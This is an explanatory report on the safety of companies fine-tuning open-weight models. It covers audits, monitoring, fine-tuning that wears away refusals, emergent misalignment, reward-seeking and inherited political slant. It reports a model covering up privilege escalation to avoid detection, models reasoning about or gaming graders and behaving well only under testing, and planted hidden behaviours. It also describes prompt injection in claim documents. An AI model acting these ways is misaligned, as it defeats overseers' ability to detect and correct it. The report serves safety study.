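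Anthropic, where Mossing works, has used the method to examine its own models before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the company's researchers found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself more privileges on a computer system and then removed the evidence. The verbaliser described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Someone who could read only the model's output might have mistaken the deletion for routine cleanup.

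Bazzani and Mossing tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They used it to judge a blogger's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The activations therefore held information that was missing from the model's direct answers.

The method's descriptions often contain false claims, and producing one for every token of a long transcript costs too much. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which such methods did not help predict whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour, which is often what an insurer needs to know. If a claimant asks whether she would have got a higher offer at another address, Calder's best approach is to change the address and run the claim again, which requires a fixed version of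 the model but not the activations.

A company may not have to build these tools itself, because researchers have released verbalisers for four open-weight models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether the verbalisers still work after somebody has fine-tuned the model. For each model, they used 20 copies that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from each copy's and gave the difference to the verbaliser. This recovered the secret word for most copies before they had written anything.

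The verbalisers lost little accuracy on lightly fine-tuned copies of three of the models and noticeably more on Llama-3.3-70B, the largest. The verbaliser became unusable on a version of Qwen2.5 that had gone through continued pre-training on more than 5.5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning with LoRA on Calder's two thousand claims would probably leave such a tool working. Companies that change their models the most may have to pay for new tools.

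Auditors can sometimes find a hidden fault more reliably by reading a model's text than by reading its activations. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat, it found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many fragments of plain text for the tested model to continue. None of the tools that worked on the model's internals did as well, and one lowered the rate to 22.3%.

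Blasi Núñez and colleagues got the opposite ranking on three models trained to give harmful advice. Three methods based on activations averaged between 2.7 and 3.6 on a five-point scale, against 1.8 for an investigator without them. But that investigator could send at most five prompts, so the two results are compatible. Internal methods may help most when nobody has the time or imagination for thorough questioning. Both groups tested behaviours that researchers had planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether the benefits carry over to faults that arise naturally.

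Even so, owners have an advantage. Sheshadri and colleagues' best tool needed no activations, but it had to feed the model text outside the usual chat format, which a provider's interface may not allow. An owner can feed its model any text.

### Access without expertise

Having access to a model doesn't mean being able to examine it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which turned up good evidence often failed to help their investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool, couldn't tell the evidence from the noise, or had the evidence but drew no conclusion from it. A stronger model might do better, but an insurer's only data scientist could easily make the same mistakes.

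Thomson Reuters shows how much a capable owner can do to test and shape its model. Its team built a set of tests called CapTrack to compare each new version of the model with the one it came from. The tests cover what the model can do, how it behaves by default and whether it follows required formats. The team also chose the written principles it trained the model to follow, drawing them from an open project that accepts public contributions. A customer renting a model could not have made that choice. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the model always follows the principles.

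Most companies have no team like this. Calder might have two engineers who can fine-tune a model and nobody who has searched one for a hidden trigger. It could hire a consultant, who would have much better access to Calder's model than to a rented one, or use an AI investigator, which would cost less. Without either, the extra access is of little use, and Calder may know less about its own model than a large laboratory's customer can learn about a rented one from the laboratory's published tests.

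The owner is also judging its own product. Calder's engineers would write the tests, run them and report to the manager who approved the budget. They would test for the problems they had thought of while building the model. Large laboratories have the same conflict of interest, with more money at stake, but a customer choosing between two of them has no reason to hide either one's faults and can leave if the tests go badly. Calder can abandon its model too, but it would have to write off what it spent.

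### What a provider sees, and what ends when a company leaves

A provider can check who its customers are, look for signs of misuse in what they send and enforce its rules. Usually software flags a request or a pattern of requests, a person reviews the case, and the provider warns the customer, restricts the account or closes it. A ban interrupts the misuse, and the investigation may lead to other accounts the same group controls, but a determined person can still open another account under a false name or download an open-weight model. The provider can also correct a fault in the model for everybody.

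In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling how people use models after training. Major commercial providers already use the basic technology for 15 of them, though Ansari notes that this is weak evidence of how well it would withstand an attack. He assumed in his ratings that whoever runs the model cooperates and that the user is not exceptionally skilled. He found no method adequate against a capable state running the model itself.

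When Calder runs its own model, oversight depends on Calder's cooperation. If a handler uses the model to write convincing invoices for repairs that never happened, Calder wants to catch him and can compare his prompts with its payment records, which a provider could not do. In-house monitoring could therefore work better than a provider's for crimes against the company, provided that Calder sets it up.

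But if Calder's managers use the model to write letters that mislead claimants about their rights, nobody outside the company will see the prompts, and the managers decide whether anyone inside reviews them. A provider might not have caught this either, since its software is more likely to look for cyberattacks than for misleading letters. But its terms of use would have applied to the managers as well as the handler.

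How much the public loses when a laboratory can no longer monitor a model depends on what the model can do. The loss is small for a small model that reads only insurance claims, but greater for a large general model that could help someone break into a hospital's computers. A company can download the large model as easily as the small one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note that developers can publish filters along with an open-weight model, but that anyone running the model can easily disable them.

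Some outside control may remain if a company rents its machines from a cloud provider. Ansari points out that fine-tuning can remove the protections inside a model while controls on the surrounding platform remain. The provider knows who pays for the chips and can close the account, though it would not ordinarily read the prompts. A company with its own servers avoids even this check.

Renting a model now also gives a company some of the control that comes with owning one. Under the retention arrangements that OpenAI and Anthropic offered in 2026, a customer can keep its records and have its own staff review the alerts. The laboratory still writes the software that looks for misuse, and can still cut the customer off. It loses both of these controls when a company switches to its own model.

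### What companies publish about their models

If Calder uses its model only in-house, outsiders may not know that it exists. Companies that sell access to their models have more reason to describe them. The reports on Thomson and Composer 2 are unusually detailed about training, but they differ a great deal in how they cover safety.

Much of the red teaming that MosaicML planned to sell as a service in 2023 is now available as software. Thomson Reuters used Promptfoo, a package that generates hostile or misleading prompts, sends them to a model and grades the answers. The team chose 22 kinds of test, including attempts to extract personal data, make the model invent facts and get help with something harmful. It started with 3,867 prompts and made another 7,300 by altering some of them, for example replacing letters with similar-looking symbols or adding a standard text designed to get round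 refusals.

In its reasoning mode, Thomson passed 93.35% of the 11,167 test cases, compared with 95.93% for the Qwen model it is based on. Thomson did worst on the reliability of information. It failed about 370 of the 4,190 cases on harmful content and misuse.

An outsider cannot tell from these figures how the model would fare against a persistent attacker. Thomson Reuters gave every model the same prompts, fixed in advance. This made the comparison fair but excluded attacks that adapt to the model's answers. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, wrote about two thirds of the original prompts and graded all the answers, and nobody checked its grades against human judgement. Chen and colleagues acknowledge all this and write that the results "should not be interpreted as a general safety certification".

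Before the release, Thomson Reuters also let some academics who work on law and AI test the model, and it has promised access to more outsiders. It published the smaller model's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can examine that model with white-box methods, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not allow for their leading models. A company that trains partly on its own documents can therefore still permit public scrutiny. This is easier when the documents are mostly about law and tax, and Calder could not do the same with medical letters.

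Cursor published much less about safety. The main text of its report on Composer 2 covers coding skill, cost, code quality and the handling of ambiguous requests and interruptions. It has no results on whether the model would help someone write malicious software, although Composer 2 can run commands and search the web. Cursor did restrict the model's internet access during training, which protected outsiders at that stage. Cursor may have run other tests privately, but customers cannot rely on unpublished results.

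The public also learned late which model Composer 2 was built on. Cursor confirmed that it had started from Moonshot's model only after users noticed references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Anyone who wanted to look up known faults in the base model would have needed that information at launch.

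The large laboratories publish system cards, long documents that accompany a new model and report tests for dangerous abilities, misuse and unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's findings about Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview describe specific things a model did, including some that reflect badly on it, and possible reasons for them based on its activations. Neither Thomson Reuters' safety tests nor the main text on Composer 2 contains such an investigation.

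Holding every company to that standard would be unreasonable, since an assistant that summarises contracts for lawyers poses fewer risks than a general model with more than a billion users. The company reports also disclose details that laboratories usually keep private. Chen and colleagues, for example, name their base model, describe their data mixture and give the number of chip-hours. But a laboratory's system card covers the model as it was released. Once a company has trained an open-weight model further, its customers can't assume that the original developer's test results still apply.

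### Auditing thousands of developers

Independent auditors could check both what companies publish and what they keep confidential. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system in which outside experts get secure access to confidential information, verify a developer's claims and publish their conclusions. They compare it with financial auditing, where companies already show outsiders their private accounts. The auditors would look at the whole company, including its security, internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions.

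The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, they see more confidential information and take less on trust. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and, in the near term, the second for the companies closest to the state of the art. They say the third and fourth are not yet feasible.

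Whether any of this would apply to Calder depends on the meaning of "frontier", which Brundage and colleagues define as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. Thomson plausibly qualifies, because Chen and colleagues rate even its base model as comparable to the leading models of November 2025, nine months before Thomson's launch. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail by six to twelve months. A company that adapts one of these soon after release could have a frontier model on its servers without doing any frontier research. But the proposal's title refers to "leading AI companies", and its recommendations suit a few large developers much better than a thousand insurers and law firms.

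A shortage of auditors is an obvious obstacle. Suppose, for illustration, that a modest audit takes four specialists two months, though a thorough one could easily take longer. Auditing a thousand companies in a year would then take about 670 full-time specialists, each of whom would have to understand language models, computer security and corporate governance. Brundage and colleagues already list increasing the number of auditors quickly, without lowering quality, among the most urgent problems for the large developers alone.

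Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want a new review after each major change, such as a new release, and automatic monitoring in between. A laboratory can spread that cost over millions of customers. Thomson Reuters kept replacing its base model during development, and a small company that did the same after launch might spend more on audits than on training.

Under a lighter scheme, auditors could study a popular open-weight model once, in depth, then check only what each company had changed and how it used the result. Many companies build on the same few open-weight models, and auditors can test the published weights without asking the developer's permission. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried an early version of the first check when they compared a fine-tuned model with its original. Companies could let auditors run tests on their modified models without letting them copy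 the models, which Casper, Ezell and colleagues call "de facto" white-box access.

Some smaller companies could have a reason to accept audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the frontier AI they buy, with stricter rules for health and defence, and that they settle how far insurance covers harm from AI. A start-up that wants to sell its model to a hospital might then pay for an audit the law doesn't require. Calder, which sells only insurance and uses its model only on its own claims, would be under much less pressure to do so.

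Under the lighter scheme, auditors still could not see how the original developer trained the base model unless that developer cooperated. The scheme would also save work only if the findings about the base model mostly still held after each company's further training, and auditors could not assume this even after a small amount of fine-tuning.

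## How further training weakens a model's safeguards

Auditors who have examined an open-weight model can't assume that its safeguards will still work after a company trains it further. This affects the fifth premise of the case for ownership, that each owner can keep its model as safe as a large laboratory would. Calder Mutual is a fair test of that premise because it means no harm and would train only on its own claims files.

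### Why harmless examples can wear refusals away

During post-training, developers pair harmful requests with refusals, or reward the model for refusing. The model learns to give a high probability to an opening such as "I'm sorry" when a request resembles those in training. Because it writes one token at a time, the opening largely determines what follows. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that safety training mainly affects these first few tokens.

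Calder then fine-tunes the model on two thousand claims, each paired with a good assessment. Every example answers the request, so the model can lose its tendency to refuse, just as it might lose its Spanish, without increasing the error that training reduces.

Most training examples make refusals only slightly less likely, because the model would have answered them anyway. If it had a 3% chance of refusing, answering adds −log 0.97, or about 0.03, to the error. But if a file describes how a policyholder set fire to his own shop, and the model would refuse to discuss it nine times in ten, answering adds −log 0.1, or about 2.3. Training can remove most of that error by making a refusal less likely. The model might learn only to discuss arson claims, but its safeguards weaken if it instead becomes more willing to answer any request.

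*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of Llama 3 8B before and after harmless fine-tuning. It found one pattern that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and another that separates complying from refusing. The two patterns were almost unrelated in the model's middle layers. After fine-tuning, the activations still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but they had shifted a long way towards complying. The model answered harmful requests even though it had kept the information that they were harmful.

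*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* followed the weights themselves during training. Its researchers compared a model with a copy trained on harmful answers, and took the difference V between the two sets of weights as a "danger" direction. They then measured how far harmless training had moved the model along it after t steps:

$$p(t)=\Big\langle \theta_t-\theta_0,\ \frac{V}{\lVert V\rVert}\Big\rangle$$

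Here θ<sub>0</sub> is the weights at the start and θ<sub>t</sub> the weights at step t. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 harmless examples, p rose throughout. By the time p had reached about 6, the model's safety score had fallen only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1, even though the weights were changing more slowly. A company that tested its model halfway through such a run would have found little wrong with it.

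### How much safety ordinary data costs

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave the first demonstration. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Then they sent each model 330 requests that the two companies' own usage policies forbid, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After one pass through a collection called Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Fraud was among the categories that suffered most, which an insurer might want to know. (Someone who wants to remove the refusals on purpose needs far less data.)

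Fine-tuning a rented model carries the same risk, since OpenAI held the weights of GPT-3.5 and ran the training that weakened its safeguards. But a provider can build precautions into every customer's training job, while a company with its own copy has to think of them itself.

Later studies disagree about how much further training weakens safeguards. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary data hardly weakened them. Llama 3.1 8B's average harmfulness score rose from 1.01 to 1.13 on a five-point scale after training on 1,000 cleaned-up Alpaca examples. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found severe weakening in the same model. The amount of training probably explains much of the difference, as their own results suggest. The table shows the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer on HarmBench, a standard test. Dolly is another public collection of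 instructions.

| Harmless training data | Before training | After 1,000 random examples | After 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 9.5% | 14.0% | 47.5% |
| Dolly | 9.5% | 13.0% | 80.0% |

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* reports the same tendency, with a safety score of 3.8 after training on 3,000 Alpaca examples and −0.3 after 50,000. With two thousand claims, Calder would be near the mild end of that range. All of these experiments are far smaller than a run of billions of tokens, so a company planning continued pre-training can learn little from them about what to expect.

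The choice of examples matters as well as their number. The same researchers scored harmless Dolly examples by how far each would push the weights in the dangerous direction, divided them into five groups of 1,000 and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each group. The copy trained on the riskiest group gave harmful answers to 71% of harmful requests, compared with 3% for the copy trained on the safest group. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that open-ended questions with long answers tended to weaken the safeguards most.

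*Safety Offset Learning* offers an explanation. Its researchers reworded harmless requests so that the model tended to refuse them, and kept the original harmless answers. A content filter flagged none of the examples. Training on 1,000 of them raised Llama 3.1 8B's average harmfulness score to 2.82, while training on openly harmful answers raised it to 4.64. The model refused ordinary requests about as rarely as before, so tests of its everyday work would not have revealed the change.

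In one experiment, the damage to a model's safeguards depended on where the researchers placed alarming words in harmless requests. When the words always came at the end, the model refused 94% of these requests before training, and after training it still refused all but 5% of truly harmful ones. When the position varied, the model refused 91% of the harmless requests before training and failed to refuse 69% of the harmful ones afterwards. The researchers infer that the model learned to ignore the ending in the first case and became more compliant in general in the second. They ran each condition once, so only large differences like this one mean much.

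The researchers built this data to do damage, but a company could assemble something similar by accident. Claims files often describe arson, burglary and poisoned dogs. If the base model keeps refusing to assess such claims, Calder's engineers will treat the refusals as a fault and collect examples to train the model to stop refusing. A criminal law firm or a hospital would be in the same position.

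### Fine-tuned models that people have published

Laboratory experiments can exaggerate what happens in practice. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested models that other people had fine-tuned and shared. It compared eight models based on Llama-3.2-1B and four based on Qwen3-1.7B with the official versions, using 15 public tests with 12,538 prompts in all.

On a 100-point scale, the Llama group's average safety score was 4.9 points below the official model's. One of the group's eight models is Meta's version from before instruction training, which isn't a fine-tune of the official model. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. The Qwen group's average safety score rose by 0.7 points.

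The results varied widely around the averages. One Qwen model for writing code lost 13.5 points, and another for operating software tools gained 18.5. The Qwen models' scores for accepting harmless requests also fell by 20 points on average, so fine-tuning can leave a company with a model that refuses reasonable requests from its customers.

These results can't show what happens to a typical company's model. Most of the models are very small. Han and Takahashi chose them partly for their documentation and deliberately included some that people had made unsafe. The three AI judges that scored the answers all agreed on only 22% of them. The samples of larger models were smaller, with four fine-tunes each. Average safety rose by 1.4 points at 8 billion weights and fell by 2.3 points at 27 billion.

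Thomson Reuters' model is one of the milder cases. Its red-teaming pass rate was less than three percentage points below that of its Qwen base, but it failed about 60% more often, even though a well-funded team had worked on it carefully.

### Emergent misalignment

Besides removing a model's refusals, further training can make it give harmful answers to people who ask for nothing harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of answers that contained insecure code and did not mention the flaws. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. It gave answers like these about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions. Nathan Labenz, who had asked Frankle about red teaming in 2023, was one of the researchers.

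The broad change did not appear when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The apparent purpose of an answer seems to affect what a model learns from it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the bad behaviour was broad but uneven across questions. They tried different training schedules and found no run that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. They could partly predict how the fine-tuned model would do on a question from the original model's activations on it, which suggests that the outcome depends on the starting model as well as the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examines whether the effect is robust, which remains an open question.

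Most companies are unlikely to train on data as uniformly bad as Betley and colleagues' code, but a company's archive can still contain a consistent fault that nobody has labelled. If Calder spent years underpaying claimants who didn't complain, its model would probably learn to do the same. It is much less clear that the model would also start giving bad advice about medicines, and Calder would have to test it to find out.

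### Learning to please the grader

Cursor and Thomson Reuters both used reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores the model's attempts. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes two problems that can arise. In reward hacking, a model happens to score well by doing something its designers did not intend. In reward-seeking, it reasons about what will score well and acts on that.

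Suppose Calder rewards its model whenever a handler approves a draft unchanged. If tired handlers approve confident drafts more readily, the model may learn to sound confident, which is reward hacking. If the model infers that handlers check only the final sum, and is careful only about that sum, it is also reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the model can behave perfectly whenever a good grader is watching.

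In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. The researchers measured reward-seeking by how much the copies' behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's stated preferences.

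They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. In a separate test, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b became more than twice as sensitive to what the grader supposedly rewarded after being trained to cheat on tests.

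The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the results do not describe the model that OpenAI's customers used. They may still be relevant to companies that start from a finished model, because those companies add their own reinforcement learning after the original developer's safety training. Unless a company then does more safety training, no later step corrects any problems this training introduces.

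*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One person's attempt during a training course can't settle the matter, but it counts against treating reward-seeking as inevitable.

Such a habit could spread even if it starts out rare. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts involve guessing what the grader will reward, that these earn an average reward of 0.6 against 0.5 for the rest, and that each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of attempt in proportion to its average reward. The odds of the habit then grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, and after 25 rounds it appears in about half of all attempts. Real training is more complicated. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and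 colleagues, gives a formal account of the pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it against several training set-ups.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Guessing what graders will reward can earn reward on every task, while a trick that exploits one grader works only on that grader's task. If this is right, Calder's training on a single task is more likely to produce a particular trick than general reward-seeking. Cursor, which trains on many kinds of programming work, might have more reason to worry about general reward-seeking.

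### How well the repairs work

Calder could screen its examples before training. An ordinary content filter would be little help, because the damaging examples look harmless. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues instead scored each example by how far it would shift the model towards complying, and dropped the riskiest fifth. For Llama 3.1 8B, this cut harmful answers on HarmBench from 47.5% to 14.5% after training on the Alpaca dataset, and from 80% to 37.5% after training on Dolly. The figure before any fine-tuning was 9.5%, so even with screening, the Dolly-trained model gave harmful answers about four times as often as the original. Their Dolly results for two other models repeat some rows of figures exactly, probably because of a copying error, so the Llama 3.1 figures are safer to rely on.

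The scores from *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* have a practical advantage for small teams because they carry over between models. Scores computed with Qwen3-8B also ranked risk correctly for versions with 14 and 32 billion weights. But the method requires a company to train a deliberately harmful copy of a model for comparison, which many managers would be reluctant to approve.

Mixing refusals into the training data is simpler. Qi and colleagues added examples of harmful requests being refused to the Alpaca data. GPT-3.5's rate of very harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 examples and 19.7% with 500, but was 22.1% with 1,000. All three rates are far above the original 5.5%.

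Merging, which averages a model's weights from before and after training, might also help. Thomson Reuters did this to preserve its model's general abilities. If the trained version has a share *a* in the average, the merged model drifts *a* times as far in the dangerous direction as the trained one. The safety score in the Qwen experiment collapsed only after a large drift, so giving the trained version a modest share might prevent the collapse. This conjecture combines two separate findings, and a company would have to test it.

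Han and Takahashi patch models that have already lost some safety. They use the official model to estimate which activations distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then use that estimate to slightly correct the fine-tuned model's weights. This requires no further training, and for a small model the estimate takes a minute or two on one older chip. The patch raised the Llama group's average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3, above the official model's 55.8. But three of the eight models became worse overall, and the 27-billion-weight Qwen models refused more harmless requests. The tests used fixed prompts, so they do not measure how well a patched model would resist a persistent attacker.

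One advantage of a separate filter is that fine-tuning the main model does not change it. Llama Guard, a free filter from Meta, labels a request or an answer as safe or harmful. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used it to judge answers, so running it as a filter could have blocked every answer they counted as harmful. Their figures cannot show how many harmful answers it missed. A general filter is also unlikely to recognise harms specific to a business, such as a polite letter that misstates a claimant's right to appeal.

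For reward hacking, Højmark and colleagues mention inoculation prompting, which narrows the gap between the instructions and what the grader rewards. As with the security-class version of the flawed code, if the instructions permit a shortcut, taking it does less to teach the model to misbehave. They note that this only partly works. The more obvious remedy is a better grader, and Calder could have a second handler check a sample of approved drafts in detail.

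### What a ten-person team could manage

Even with these repairs, a company still needs to test the model again after every training run. An 8-billion-weight model running on one modern chip would probably need only an hour or two to answer twelve thousand test prompts, and the tests are free to download.

Interpreting the results takes more skill. Suppose fine-tuning raises the true rate of harmful answers from 5% to 8%. With 330 prompts, chance typically moves the measured difference by about 1.9 points, so the team could easily miss the change. With 12,538 prompts, it moves the difference by only about 0.3 points. The results can also depend on the judge. Han and Takahashi found that relying on a single AI judge could reverse the apparent effect of their patch on safety.

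Public tests also cover only the harms their makers thought of. Calder's handlers would have to write their own prompts about misleading letters and unfair offers, and somebody would have to rewrite them as the work changed. A reward-seeking model may also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Højmark and colleagues saw models do this when the prompt stated the grader's preference. Their method avoids some of this problem, and vigji's replication suggests that one capable person can apply it to an open model.

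Ten people could therefore do most of this if at least one of them knew how and had the time, but they would have to repeat it for each new base model. For an in-house claims model with a filter, a limited set of users and a handler who reads every draft, that effort could keep the risk low even if the model lost some of its refusals. A general chatbot open to the public has only the filter. For that kind of chatbot, the fifth premise requires a small team to match a laboratory's safety staff, and the repairs tested so far seldom restore even the safeguards the model had when the team downloaded it.

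## What a company inherits from the model it builds on

When Calder Mutual downloads an open-weight model, it inherits the original developer's choices about what to train the model on and how it should answer, along with the model's safeguards, because that developer has already done nearly all of the training. Thomson Reuters, for example, started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and trained it on another 200 billion tokens. Alibaba trained the previous generation, Qwen3, on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used as much text for Qwen3.5, Thomson Reuters added about half of one per cent of the total.

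That figure understates the company's role, because the last stages of training strongly affect behaviour. Training on six thousand examples of insecure code was enough to change GPT-4o's answers on unrelated subjects. Thomson Reuters also decides where its model runs and when it changes, and in that sense the model is its own. But it can't search the text Alibaba used for training, so it can correct only the inherited faults it finds in other ways.

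### Gaps, political slant and security flaws

Gaps in knowledge are the easiest inherited flaws to notice. If the base model was trained on little text about thatched roofs, a handler will soon notice the gap in its drafts, and Calder can supply the missing facts through retrieval. A political slant could go unnoticed for years, because few people ask a claims assistant about political topics such as Taiwan.

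The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has measured such a slant. In September 2025 its AI testing centre, CAISI, reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. By August 2026 CAISI had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the reports found "deep ideological alignment" with the party. CAISI tested only for the party's narratives, so its results could not reveal a slant that an American developer had given its own model.

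In a separate report, CNAS (2026) argued that Chinese models carry ideology and security flaws to users abroad "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

A company can try to remove the slant with further training. Before Thomson Reuters trained its model on law, a joint team with Imperial College London spent several months "realigning" Qwen into an intermediate model called Snowdon. Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, said the work made the model "ethically and politically de-biased and safe to use", according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. Thomson Reuters owns the Reuters news agency, so it had a stronger reason to do this work than most companies, such as an insurer, which would probably skip it.

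Security flaws matter more to Calder. An attacker can hide instructions in the emails and files an agent reads. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed such instructions 12 times as often as agents built on leading American models. Calder's model reads surveyors' reports and repair invoices that outsiders wrote, and any of them could contain a line in white text telling it to approve the claim.

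Political training may even have made one model write less secure code. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that about 19% of the programs it had DeepSeek-R1 write had serious vulnerabilities when the request contained no politically sensitive detail, compared with 27% when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that the increase might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, which would make it a case of emergent misalignment. It did not accuse DeepSeek of planning this.

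### The House committees' investigation

In April 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes Cursor, about their use of Chinese models. In the letter to Airbnb (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the committees alleged that such models manipulate some answers and suppress others. They sent a similar request to DoorDash, the food delivery company, in July. On 20 November the committees' Republican chairmen published the results as *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report with a classified annex.

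The evidence about the companies comes largely from the companies themselves. They supplied documents, answered written questions and briefed the committees' staff, who also reviewed internal evaluation records. The House Homeland Security Committee also cites classified briefings and closed meetings with federal agencies, academics and industry. The committees consulted leading American AI developers too, who compete with the Chinese ones. The three companies are case studies, so they can't show how common such use is.

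Airbnb runs adapted versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Fortune (2025) reported that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the support agent used 13 models, including some from OpenAI and Google, but relied heavily on Qwen because it was good as well as "fast and cheap".

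DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. It counted a family only if computing and running costs had reached $5,000, so all 25 could have cost as little as $125,000 in total. The count is therefore a better measure of how widely engineers had tried these models than of how much the business relied on them. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, which it had built into a larger system, could take up to six months. It could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

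Anysphere, which makes Cursor, told the committees that it "plans to explore" phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*, notes that the company gave no decision or timetable. Anysphere is better placed than most to stop using these models, since it has already trained one from scratch with SpaceX.

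### Replacing a base model

DoorDash's two estimates probably differ so much because of the system around each model. If a program sends a model simple requests through a standard interface, an engineer can switch it to another model in an afternoon. In a larger system, engineers have adjusted the prompts, tests and other programs to one model's behavior, so switching takes longer.

A fine-tuned model takes more work to replace. Calder could not move a LoRA addition from Qwen to a model from another family, because the addition adjusts Qwen's weights. The company could still reuse its two thousand examples and its tests, and the new training would be cheap. A company that had done continued pre-training on billions of tokens would have to repeat the run, and perhaps also the experiments it ran to choose the settings.

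A developer's licence can also make a base model harder to keep or build on. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. Thomson Reuters published its own small model for academic and non-commercial use only, so a law firm would need permission to build a product on it.

Licences may become stricter for large users. In July 2026 Alibaba said it wanted to charge its biggest users, according to The Next Web. The House committees write that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such changes would affect a company's next round of training, but not the model it has already downloaded. Hron said that nothing "necessarily ties us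 to Qwen", and his team does have a habit of replacing its base model. Harvey, another legal AI company, launched a model built on Moonshot's Kimi K3 a day before Thomson Reuters launched its own.

### The case for using Chinese models

When the committees published their findings on the three companies, Airbnb declined to comment to CNBC and the other two did not respond. Chesky had answered the inquiry in May, saying of Chinese companies, "They don't have access to any data", according to Bloomberg's *Airbnb's Chesky Says US is 'Misunderstanding' Use of Chinese AI* (2026). In July a DoorDash spokesperson said the company looked forward to discussing how it used AI "safely and responsibly", according to Quartz (2026).

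Chesky is right that a downloaded model sends no text to Alibaba unless someone sets up the software to do so. The committees agree that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. His answer doesn't address their other worry about what the model writes, since a model that gives Airbnb guests slanted answers would do so wherever it runs.

Airbnb and DoorDash also told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese model developer. This weakens the accusation that American customers are financing Chinese AI. It also makes adoption hard to measure, because there are no sales to count.

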